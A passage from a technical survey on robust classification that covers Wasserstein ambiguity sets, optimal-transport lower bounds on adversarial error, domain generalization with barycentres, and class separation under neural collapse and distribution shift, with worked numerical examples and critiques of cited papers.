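If $\theta_-+\theta_+\ge W(Q_-,Q_+)$, the Wasserstein balls of radius $\theta_-$ around $Q_-$ and radius $\theta_+$ around $Q_+$ overlap. Moving each piece of probability a fraction $t=\theta_-/(\theta_-+\theta_+)$ of the way along an optimal transport plan from $Q_-$ to $Q_+$ produces a distribution $M$ that lies in both balls. Its distance from $Q_-$ is at most $t\,W(Q_-,Q_+)\le\theta_-$, and its distance from $Q_+$ is at most $(1-t)\,W(Q_-,Q_+)\le\theta_+$. The argument works for Wasserstein distances of every order.

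The adversary can now give both classes the distribution $M$. If a classifier chooses the upper label at input $x$ with probability $h(x)$, its average error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_M[h(x)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_M[1-h(x)]=\tfrac12.$$

This holds for every $h$, so no classifier can have a worst-case error below 50%, however flexible it is and however much data it has. Tossing a coin achieves 50% and is therefore optimal. If one class is rarer, the lowest possible worst-case error is that class's share, which a classifier reaches by always predicting the other class. When the radii add up to less than the distance between the centres, no distribution can belong to both sets, by the triangle inequality.

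In the two-class example, the classes are normal distributions centred at 0 and 4, at distance 4 from each other at every order. With radii of 2 and 2, the normal distribution centred at 2 belongs to both balls. With radii of 1 and 3, the one centred at 1 belongs to both. Making the classes narrower raises the separation ratio but does not separate the balls. Even if the classes have almost no spread, the balls around them still meet at 2 when both radii are 2.

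### Disjoint balls can share most of their mass

Disjoint balls are necessary for a worst-case error below 50%, but they don't guarantee a low error. Classification error depends on how much probability the two classes share, and they can share almost all of it and still be a large transport distance apart if the remainder has to move far. Suppose every input of one class lies at 0, while the other class has 99% of its inputs at 0 and 1% at 40. At order 2, the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.01\times40^2}=4$, the same as in the two-class example. Balls of radius 1 around them are disjoint, but the best classifier has an error of 49.5% even if the adversary does nothing.

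The two normal classes overlap little at first, so here the adversary has to create most of the overlap. The table gives the lowest worst-case error that any rule, including a randomized one, can achieve when the ambiguity sets of both classes have the same radius.

| Radius of each ball | Order 1 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 34% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 31% |
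| 2 | 50% | 50% |

At a radius of 1, the balls are far from touching, since their radii add up to 2 and their centres are 4 apart. An order-1 adversary can still make the classes share 68% of their mass. The rule that limits the worst-case error to 34% always assigns the lower label below about −0.5 and the upper label above about 4.5. In between, the label is random, with probabilities that change linearly. On the original classes, this rule has an error of 14%, compared with 2.3% for the threshold at 2, but the threshold's worst-case error is 68%.

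### Least favourable distributions

The least favourable distributions are the pair, one from each ball, that is hardest to tell apart. For the neighbourhoods that Huber studied in 1965, they have an explicit form, and the capped ratio test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between them. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces how later researchers extended this approach to sets defined by moments, kernels and samples.

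Huber assumed that the nominal distributions were known. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) shows that his test can fail when they are replaced by a few training samples. If the two classes have no training inputs in common, the ratio of their probabilities is zero or infinite at every training input. Huber's solution then moves a fixed share of each class's probability onto the other class's training inputs and spreads it evenly over them, regardless of distance, which makes the test useless. With order-1 Wasserstein balls around the samples, the solution takes the distances into account.

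For a fixed pair $P_-$ and $P_+$, the best test picks the class with the higher density at each input. The sum of its two error rates is the mass the distributions share,

$$\int\min(p_-,p_+)=1-\mathrm{TV}(P_-,P_+),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The least favourable distributions are therefore the pair with the smallest total variation distance. Xie and colleagues prove that the order of the game does not matter. The lowest worst-case error of any single test equals the error of the best test against the least favourable pair, so one can find the pair first and derive the test from it.

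The search for a least favourable pair, which ranges over infinitely many numbers, reduces to a convex problem on the training inputs. To make some probability from an input of one class coincide with some from an input of the other, the adversary must move both pieces to a common point. By the triangle inequality, the total distance they move is at least the distance between the two inputs, and moving one piece all the way to the other achieves this minimum. Some least favourable pair therefore places probability only on training inputs. Once the pairwise distances are known, the size of the problem depends on the number of examples and not on the dimension of the inputs.

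In one of their examples, the first class has a single training input at −2 and the second has one at 1 and one at 3. The centres of the two ambiguity sets are 4 apart and each set has radius 1, so the adversary has a combined budget of 2. It first merges the mass at −2 and 1, the closest pair of inputs. This merges half the mass and uses $0.5\times3=1.5$ of the budget. The remaining 0.5 is enough to merge another tenth of the mass over the distance of 5 between −2 and 3. The least favourable distributions therefore share 60% of their mass, and the average error is 30%. They have equal probability at the input 1, where the optimal test chooses the first class with probability 0.4. If that input is moved to 2, further from the first class, this probability falls to 0.2.

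Several tests can be optimal away from the training inputs, and Xie and colleagues choose one by smoothing the least favourable distributions. They choose the radii so that the balls contain a pair of distributions with the same optimal test as the true pair. Their bound on the required radius shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, as slowly as the radius needed to contain the source distribution.

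Nguyen, Si and Blanchet (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Classification Using an Optimistic Score Ratio*, also give each class its own set but use a different decision rule. Their sets limit how far the mean and covariance can be from their estimates. The rule scores each new input under the member of each set that makes it most plausible, then compares the two scores. In the two-class example, the sets start to overlap at a radius of about 1.6 in the paper's units, where both contain every distribution with mean 2 and variance 5. The rule can still prefer the lower class for an input at 0, because some members of that class's set make the input more plausible than any member of the other set does. But if both classes turn out to have the same distribution, the 50% limit applies to this rule too.

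### When each input can move only so far

When the Wasserstein distance has order ∞, each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, as in adversarial training. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) express the lowest achievable error in this case as a transport problem between the classes.

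Take one example from each class. If they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the adversary can move both to the same point, and a classifier gets at most one of them right. Now pair off all the examples of one class with those of the other, and let $D_\varepsilon$ be the smallest possible share of pairs that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The remaining share, $1-D_\varepsilon$, consists of pairs that cost the classifier at least one error each, so

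$$\text{lowest achievable error}=\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

The pairing argument gives only a lower bound on the error. For finite samples, a classical theorem on matching shows that this bound can be attained. By this theorem, the largest number of conflicting pairs with no example in common equals the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no conflicts. A classifier can misclassify only those examples and classify the rest correctly. Suppose the lower class has training inputs at 0, 1 and 3, the upper class has them at 4, 5 and 7, and $\varepsilon=1$. The only conflicts involve the input at 3. A threshold at 2.5 misclassifies that input but classifies the other five correctly under any shift of up to $\varepsilon$, so the lowest error is one in six.

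Pydi and Jog also show that this error reaches 50% exactly when the order-∞ distance between the classes is at most $2\varepsilon$, that is, when the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the two classes overlap. For two normal classes with equal variances, the midpoint threshold is the best rule until the balls touch. When they touch, always predicting the same class is equally good, and for any larger $\varepsilon$ the threshold is worse than chance.

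The order matters for when this happens. In one of their examples, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other always lies at 0, so the order-1 distance is ½ and the order-∞ distance is 1. With radii of ¼, the order-1 balls already meet and the error is 50%, while at order ∞ it is 25%. (Pydi and Jog use a budget of ¾ and report a gap there, but at that budget their own theorem gives 50% for both orders.)

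In several dimensions, how we measure the adversary's moves also matters. Bhagoji and colleagues study normally distributed classes under an adversary that can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose the class means differ by 4 in a single feature, or by 0.4 in each of 100 independent features, and every feature has standard deviation 1. Without an adversary, the lowest possible error is 2.3% in both cases. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it rises to 3.6% in the first case and 50% in the second, because the adversary can erase a difference of 0.4 in every feature at once.

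### Lower bounds for images

For image data, computing the bound requires only the distances between pairs of images and a standard matching algorithm. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, using 2,000 training images per class and measuring changes by Euclidean length. The gap between the bound and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the allowed change grew. Training stopped converging when the allowed change exceeded 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on the MNIST digits. But the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart by the transport bound, which reaches 50% error only at a much larger allowed change than on MNIST, so the overlap of the training classes explains little of the networks' difficulty.

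The same holds when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Pydi and Jog found that for classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10, the lower bound on error stays at zero for changes of up to 40/255, five times the limit in the usual tests. They caution that this result applies to the training images, not to the distribution behind them. A few thousand images leave large gaps in a space with thousands of dimensions, so images from different classes seldom lie close together. When they replaced each image with a cloud of noisy copies, the bound at a Euclidean budget of 3 rose from zero to 25%. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images from the two classes.

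With more than two classes, conflicts can involve three or more examples. If the adversary can move examples of three classes to one point, a classifier gets at most one of the three right, so its error is at least two thirds. Counting only the pairwise conflicts gives a lower bound of only one half. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) found that this difference hardly matters in practice. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, adding 3 million three-way conflicts and 10 million four-way ones did not change the bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) ignores the higher-order conflicts to make the computation feasible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025)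 extends the approach beyond the zero-one loss.

### Balls built from several source domains

All these results take the radii as given. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022) derive the radii from data. They study domain generalization, where a learner has labelled data from several sources, called domains, and must classify data from a new one. They assume that the classes are equally common across domains and that only a few labelled images per class are available.

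The centre of each class's ball is a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average distance to the class's distributions in the source domains. If the lower class is normally distributed in three domains, with means −1, 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, its barycentre is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while pooling the data would give a wider mixture. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) counts this as an advantage of barycentres, but warns that the barycentre of two samples is highly sensitive to small changes in the data.

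The radius is the largest order-2 distance from the barycentre to any source domain, so each ball contains every version of the class seen in training. In the example, the lower class has a radius of 1. If the upper class is centred at 3, 4 and 5, its radius is also 1 and the balls are disjoint.

On real images, the ambiguity sets overlapped. VLCS combines four photograph collections that share five classes (birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people). For all ten pairs of classes, the two radii added up to more than the distance between the barycentres so, by the overlap argument, the adversary can make any two classes identical. It can do this to two pairs at once, so every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 40% over the five classes.

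The ambiguity sets can overlap even when the classes are easy to separate in every domain. Suppose the class centres are at −2 and 2 in one domain, at 0 and 4 in a second, and at 2 and 6 in a third. Within each domain the classes are 4 apart and the best error is 2.3%. But the balls that cover all three domains are centred at 0 and 4 and have radius 2, so they meet. The adversary can then pair the lower class from the third domain with the upper class from the first, although no domain contains that pair, because separate balls don't record that the two classes move together.

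Sets that keep this information are less pessimistic. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) describes one such set, which contains all mixtures of the source distributions. With the three domains above, its worst-case error at a threshold of 2 is 25% instead of 50%. Kim and colleagues build a set from mixtures of the sources' label probabilities, which also keeps each domain's classes together. The first set offers no protection against shifts that no mixture of the sources can reproduce. The second has this limitation only for changes in how the label depends on the input, because it takes its inputs from the target and allows their distribution to vary.

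### Requiring the worst cases to stay apart

Wang and colleagues keep the large balls and restrict the adversary instead. The distributions it chooses for any two classes $u$ and $v$ must satisfy

$$W_2(P_u,P_v)\ge\delta,$$

with $\delta$ tuned on validation data. This makes the problem well posed again, but it does so by removing the hardest targets from the ambiguity set. Nothing in training makes the classes of a new domain lie further apart. If they are closer than $\delta$ there, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the source data cannot show whether they will be.

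The error can be high even when the target satisfies the condition. Suppose the radii in the two-class example are 2 and $\delta$ is 4, the distance between the original classes. The adversary can move half of the lower class down by 2 and half up by 2, which gives an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at −2 and 2. Doing the same to the upper class gives a mixture centred at 2 and 6. Each mixture is in its class's ball, and the two are 4 apart because the second is a copy of the first shifted by 4. But half of each mixture is the same normal distribution centred at 2, so no classifier has an error below 25%.

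The algorithm enforces an even weaker condition. A lower bound on the Wasserstein distance must hold for every transport plan, but the convex problem that Wang and colleagues solve requires only that some plan between the two distributions have a cost of at least $\delta^2$. Even two identical classes can satisfy this. If both have half their inputs at 0 and half at 4, a plan that swaps the halves has a cost of 16, which is enough for any $\delta$ up to 4, although the Wasserstein distance is zero. In general, identical classes satisfy the condition whenever their inputs' root-mean-square distance from the mean is at least $\delta/\sqrt2$.

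Another simplification in the algorithm works in the opposite direction, weakening the adversary by allowing probability only at the locations of the barycentre samples. Xie and colleagues showed that this restriction loses nothing for order-1 balls around samples, but with squared distances the adversary can make two inputs coincide within smaller radii by moving both to the midpoint. If the classes consist of single points at 0 and 4 and both radii are 2, the full balls share the point at 2. If probability is allowed only at 0 and 4, the adversary can move only a quarter of each class, since $0.25\times4^2=2^2$, and the best classifier's error is 25% instead of 50%. The solver may therefore return distinguishable classes even when the balls overlap, because of this restriction rather than anything about the target.

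*Class-Conditioned Domain Generalization via Wasserstein Distributional Robust Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method, which handled overlap by shrinking both balls step by step until the worst-case distributions differed significantly in a chi-squared test. The smaller balls may no longer contain all the source domains. The task was to decide from 17 measurements whether a battery should be retired, with four test conditions as sources and a fifth as the target. Shrinking the radii raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.6% at the easiest of six difficulty levels, and from 40.2% to 68.1% at the fourth. The robust method is a compromise for users who cannot tell which source to trust. At the easiest level, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on only one of the sources reached 92.9%, while training on another gave 8.3%, which means that this source's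 labels were nearly reversed relative to the target.

### Adapting to a batch of target inputs

At test time, the 2022 method also computes the optimal transport plan from a batch of unlabelled target inputs to the barycentre samples of all the classes. It then gives each target input the label with the highest total probability under the least favourable distributions, weighting each sample by how much of the input the plan moves to it. If both normal classes have moved up by 1, the plan moves every input back by 1, and the error returns to about 2.3%.

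This step depends heavily on the assumption of equal class proportions. Suppose the classes have not moved, but 90% of the target inputs come from the lower class. Half of the barycentre samples belong to the upper class, so the plan must send half of the target inputs to them. About 40% of all target inputs would then be lower-class examples with the wrong label, compared with an error of 2.3% without the adaptation.

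Wang and colleagues support the step with a bound for two classes:

$$\text{target risk}\le\text{risk on the barycentre}+2M\,W_1(\mu_b,\mu_t)+\lambda.$$

Here $\mu_b$ and $\mu_t$ are the input distributions of the barycentre samples and the target, $M$ is the steepest slope of the classifier's predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined risk on both distributions of any function with that slope limit. The bound shows why bringing the two input distributions closer together can help. But it contains neither the radii nor $\delta$, so it would also apply to a classifier trained without an ambiguity set. It is also easily vacuous, since the middle term alone reaches 100% at a slope of ½ when the classes move up by 1. Computing $\lambda$ requires target labels.

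### Accuracy with few labelled images

Wang and colleagues tested the full method on VLCS, on PACS (seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and on the digits 1, 2 and 3 rotated by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Each domain served in turn as the unseen target. They trained on 2 to 25 images per class from each source domain, using features from pretrained networks. Each test set had 20 images per class, and they repeated every experiment five times with new random samples.

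With fewer than ten training images per class, the method had the best average accuracy on all three datasets, by at least 3.75% over nearest neighbours and three domain generalization methods. The largest gain over the meta-learning baseline came with two images per class. On VLCS, that advantage levelled off once there were about ten. The absolute accuracies, in percent and averaged over the four targets, remain low:

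| Dataset | Chance | 5 images, no adaptation | 5 images, with adaptation | 15 images, no adaptation | 15 images, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 20 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 48.7 | 50.3 |
| PACS | 14 | 39.1 | 43.9 | 42.4 | 48.7 |
| Rotated digits | 33 | 59.1 | 66.4 | 60.8 | 69.3 |

On VLCS, the method is wrong about half the time, even with 15 images per class from each of three source domains. Wang and colleagues report the benefit of adaptation as a relative gain, so their 10.22% on VLCS is a rise in accuracy from 45.0% to 49.6%. The benefit varies widely between targets. With 15 images per class, adaptation raised accuracy on sketches from 25.1% to 46.2%, but lowered it from 67.0% to 56.4% on Caltech-101, one of the VLCS collections. The balanced test sets favor the transport step because its assumption about class proportions holds exactly for them. Another experiment varied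 the class sizes in the source domains, but this does not test that assumption for the target.

These comparisons do not show how much the ambiguity sets contribute. The ablation removes the adaptation step but does not vary $\delta$ or the radii, and it includes no ordinary classifier trained on the same barycentre samples. Some of the advantage with very few images may therefore come from averaging the domains or from access to the target inputs.

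## Whether real classes are separated, and stay so

Robust classification is possible only if the classes lie far enough apart. For images, researchers have measured this distance both in raw pixels and in the features a trained network computes from them. Classes look well separated in pixels, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In learned features, the separation depends on training and tends to shrink when the data shift.

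### A gap that allows both accuracy and robustness

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The two normal classes are not r-separated for any positive $r$, because each has some probability everywhere on the line. If each class were cut off at a distance of 1.5 from its mean, the lower would end at 1.5 and the upper would begin at 2.5, so the gap of 1 would make them r-separated with $r=0.5$.

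Yang and colleagues prove that r-separated classes allow a classifier that makes no errors even if an adversary moves every input by up to $r$. Let $\mathcal X_i$ be the set of all inputs that class $i$ can produce, and give each class the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to }\mathcal X_i}{r}.$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. An input from class $y$ has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by up to $r$ changes each score by at most 1. The score for its own class is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the prediction stays correct, except for a possible tie when the input moves by exactly $r$.

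The theorem was a reply to the view that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a distribution on which any highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in that distribution overlap. The conflict also requires an adversary that can move each feature by at least the distance between the class means.

### Measured gaps in image datasets

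They then measured the gaps in four image datasets. Distance here is the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the transport bounds, the gaps should exceed $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most an adversary can change each pixel. The table uses the values of $\varepsilon$ that were usual in 2020:

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training images |
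|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the gaps are large enough once a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed. On SVHN, three of 73,257 images were removed. *OCCAM* (2024) extends the finding to Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes are also typically separated in the features of three networks. Among 40,000 of its training images, only four were duplicates with different labels.

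However, a gap between samples does not imply a gap between the classes they came from, as Pydi and Jog cautioned and Yang and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose we draw 10,000 inputs uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and label each by tossing a coin. The closest two inputs with different labels will be about 0.6 apart in the coordinate where they differ most, so the sample is r-separated with $r=0.3$. New inputs will also lie about that far from the training inputs with the other label, yet no classifier can predict the new inputs' labels better than chance.

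Networks predict the labels of images very well, so image classes clearly overlap very little. But this accuracy does not show how wide the gap between the classes is. Yang and colleagues think that images close to another class are rare enough not to appear in the test sets.

### Why training does not find the robust classifier

The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every input a class could produce, but a learner has only the training inputs. Yang and colleagues' experiments show how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. Their best result on attacked test images, 52%, came from combining dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, with a method that also penalizes abrupt changes in the network's output. That network classified 85% of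 unchanged images correctly, compared with 94% for ordinary training.

Results have improved since, but they remain far from what separation would allow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust network correctly classifies 75.3% of images under attack at about the same $\varepsilon$, and 93.6% of unchanged images, compared with 99.5% of unchanged images for the best ordinary network. On average, the robust networks are 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

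The required network size may be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network can fit $N$ separated training examples robustly with a number of parameters proportional to $N$ times the dimension $d$, but classifying new inputs robustly can require a number exponential in $d$. If the data lie on a simpler structure of dimension $k$, the number is exponential in $k$ instead.

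Another obstacle is the training algorithm. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data in $k$ clusters whose centres are at right angles and at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Each class consists of several clusters. A two-layer network with one neuron per cluster can withstand input changes of order $\sqrt d$. But they prove that gradient descent from small initial weights makes each neuron respond to an average of many centres. The network then fails at changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, because a small step along all the centres at once can cancel the evidence from any one of them. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, these orders are 100 and 10. Training the network to name the cluster as well as the class restores the robustness, but this requires cluster labels.

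*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of robust classification to generalization and emphasizes the amount of training data. None of this contradicts Yang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only whether a robust classifier exists.

### Spread relative to distance

A network's last layer classifies features, so the separation that matters there is between classes of features. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure it with the class-distance normalized variance,

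$$V=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean features of the two classes, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average squared distances of the features from these means. Smaller values mean tighter classes relative to the distance between them. For the two normal classes, $V=1/16$. In one dimension with equal spreads, $V=1/(4\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the separation ratio from the moment condition.

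A small $V$ limits the error of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean. An input can be closer to the wrong mean only if it lies at least half the distance between the means from its own. The average squared distance of class 1 from its mean is $\sigma_1^2$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\big(\tfrac12\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|\big)^2}=\frac{4\sigma_1^2}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}.$$

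Averaging this with the same bound for class 2 gives an error of at most $4V$. With $K$ equally common classes, an input could be closer to any of the $K-1$ wrong means than to its own, and the bound becomes $4(K-1)$ times the average $V$ over pairs of classes. Galanti and colleagues prove a version for means estimated from $n$ examples per class, where the factor is $16(K-1)(1+1/n)$.

These bounds are loose. For the two normal classes, $4V$ is 25%, compared with a true error of 2.3%, and the bound for estimated means exceeds 100%. With ten classes, the bounds guarantee an error below 10% only if the average $V$ is below 0.0028 when the means are known, or below 0.0007 when they are estimated.

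Part of the looseness comes from counting the spread in every direction. If we add 99 features to the two-class example, each with standard deviation 1 and no relation to the label, $V$ rises from 0.06 to 6.25. But the extra features change the distances to both means equally, so with known means the error is still 2.3%. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore uses a directional version that counts only the variance along the line between the two means, which stays at 0.06 in the example. This matters most for networks trained without labels, since nothing in their training directly reduces the total spread of a class. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that the directional version can explain why such networks need few labelled examples even when $V$ is large.

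### Neural collapse

Ordinary training with labels reduces $V$. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that, late in training, the features of all training images in a class gather around a single point. The class means also spread out until they are equally far apart, and the last layer comes to pick the class with the nearest mean. This is called neural collapse, and when it is complete, $V$ is zero on the training data.

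Galanti and colleagues studied whether the collapse extends to other data. For new images of the training classes, they prove that $V$ exceeds its training value by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of images per class, as long as the class means stay apart. For new classes, the bound improves as the number of training classes grows, but it requires the new and training classes to be drawn from the same distribution over classes.

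The experiments used networks trained on 5 to 60 classes from four image datasets. As training went on, $V$ also fell on new images of the same classes. It was much larger on new classes, except in a dataset of handwritten characters, but it was smaller for networks trained on more classes. The features were still useful for classifying new classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on five labelled images from each of five new classes was right 72% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

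*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), by contrast, finds that collapse occurs reliably on training data but not on test data, and that more collapse in training can go with worse performance on test data and on new tasks. The two papers' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because $V$ can fall on test data without approaching zero. But $V$ measured on the training set is clearly too low an estimate of its value in deployment, even without a distribution shift.

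### How far features can move

Tan, Yu and Yang (2026), in *PatchGen*, give a condition under which classes remain disjoint when their features are displaced. PatchGen is a network module that learns which patches of an image to rely on. The analysis assumes that an ideal choice of patches would put every feature within $r$ of its class centre, and that the centres are at least $\gamma$ apart. (Here $r$ is the radius of a class and not half the gap between classes.) If every learned feature lies within $\eta$ of the ideal one, it lies within $r+\eta$ of its class centre, so features from different classes are at least

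$$\gamma-2(r+\eta)$$

apart. The classes are therefore disjoint whenever $\gamma>2(r+\eta)$.

In the paper, $\eta$ is a learning error, and the result addresses a shift in which new classes arrive. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also holds if $\eta$ is the greatest distance that a change in deployment moves any feature. For the normal classes cut off 1.5 from their means, $\gamma=4$ and $r=1.5$. If no input moves by more than 0.3, the classes stay at least 0.4 apart. Every input is then at most 1.8 from the original centre of its own class and at least 2.2 from that of the other, so the threshold at 2 makes no errors. At $\eta=0.5$ the guaranteed gap is zero. If both classes move up by 0.8, they are still 1 apart, but the condition fails and the threshold at 2 makes errors.

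The condition requires a radius that covers every input. Only 87% of a normal class lies within 1.5 of its mean, so for the original two classes the guarantee would not cover 13% of inputs. More importantly, the result assumes that a well-separated ideal representation exists and that the network comes close to it. Tan and colleagues state that their training does not guarantee this, and that their results do not cover arbitrary shifts. PatchGen raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.9% with one standard network, but we cannot infer $r$, $\gamma$ or $\eta$ from accuracy.

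A wide gap between classes in pixels does not guarantee a wide gap in a network's features, because a small change in the pixels can move the network's output a long way. Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply the output changes near CIFAR-10 test images. The slope averaged 426 for an ordinary network and 13 for one trained with their strongest smoothness penalty. At those slopes, a pixel change of 0.031 could shift the outputs by up to about 13 in total for the ordinary network and 0.4 for the smoother one.

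### Separation on shifted images

Distribution shift can move features much farther in a network's last layer than in a middle one. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) measures how far features lie from the training distribution by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other stylized pictures of ImageNet classes, the distance was 0.04 in a middle layer and 0.34 in the last. For images with the strongest artificial corruptions, it was 0.07 and 0.38.

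For features of length 1, a cosine distance of 0.34 is a straight-line distance of about 0.83. Under complete neural collapse with many classes, the centres would be about 1.41 apart, so the PatchGen condition would allow a movement of at most 0.71 even if the classes had no spread. The comparison is rough because the measured distances are not the movements of individual images, but it suggests that shifts of this kind are too large for the guarantee.

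Moving the class means also reduces accuracy directly. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses the class means of clean CIFAR-10 images to classify corrupted ones. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the means of the corrupted classes moved away from the clean ones. $V$ does not capture this kind of failure. If both normal classes move up by 1, $V$ stays at 1/16, while the error at the old threshold rises to 8.0%.

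Corruption can also bring the classes closer together. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. They tested it on CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity rose, the variance between class means and the variance within classes both shrank. Over all 76 settings, including clean images, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the variance between classes and at 0.86 with the variance within them.

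If the distances between classes and the spread within them shrink in proportion, the classes are no harder to tell apart. Bao and colleagues' theoretical model shows when the spread shrinks less. In the model, an image's features combine a class signal, irrelevant detail, a pattern that the corruption adds to every image, and random noise, all scaled to a fixed total length. For example, if these contribute 10, 20, 50 and 5 to a corrupted image's squared length before scaling, and a clean image has only the first two, corruption reduces the variance between classes from 0.33 to 0.12 and the variance within them from 0.67 to 0.29. The ratio of within to between therefore rises from 2.0 to 2.5. The noise causes all of the rise, because the shared pattern shrinks both variances by the same proportion. The pattern can still cause errors by moving the features towards some text descriptions more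 than others.

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured separation in a different way. For each class, they recorded how often each connection in a layer makes a large contribution, and then compared the classes' frequencies using the KL divergence. The table gives the average over pairs of classes:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
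|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

Separation fell by two thirds to five sixths. ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so some of the drop may come from which classes are included. Khaitan and Banerjee tried three other measures, including distances between the features themselves, and found no consistent pattern. Under some of these measures, untrained networks separated the classes better than trained ones.

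Even where $V$ is the right measure of compactness, the layer with the lowest value is not always the best to use. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, computed $V$ for every layer of a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR images. It was lowest in the penultimate layer, as on clean images. But linear classifiers trained on labelled corrupted CIFAR-10 images reached 75.7% accuracy using features from two layers earlier, compared with 70.3% using the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-100 the best earlier layer was ahead by only one percentage point, and on clean images the penultimate layer was generally best.

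One possible reason, described in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), is that compressing each class towards a point discards detail that a classifier would need on unfamiliar data. Uselis and Oh also trained classifiers on the original training data alone. On CelebA, a classifier using an earlier layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 56.0% for retraining the last layer. But they chose that layer using validation data from the shifted distribution, so a user without such data might not find it.

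## What is guaranteed outside the set

A worst-case risk bounds the loss on every distribution in the ambiguity set and on no others. A large shift, such as from photographs to drawings, can easily move the target distribution outside a set chosen before deployment. The guarantees that can still be proved outside the set depend on how the set measures distance, how fast the loss can change, and what is known about the shift.

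For order-1 Wasserstein balls, the guarantee weakens gradually outside the ball. The worst-case risk is a concave, nonnegative function of the radius, so doubling the radius can at most double the risk. In the two-class example, the threshold at 2 has a worst-case error of 10% at a radius of 0.033, so its error on any target at distance 0.066 is at most 20%. At distance 0.33 the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

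### Bounds on the target loss

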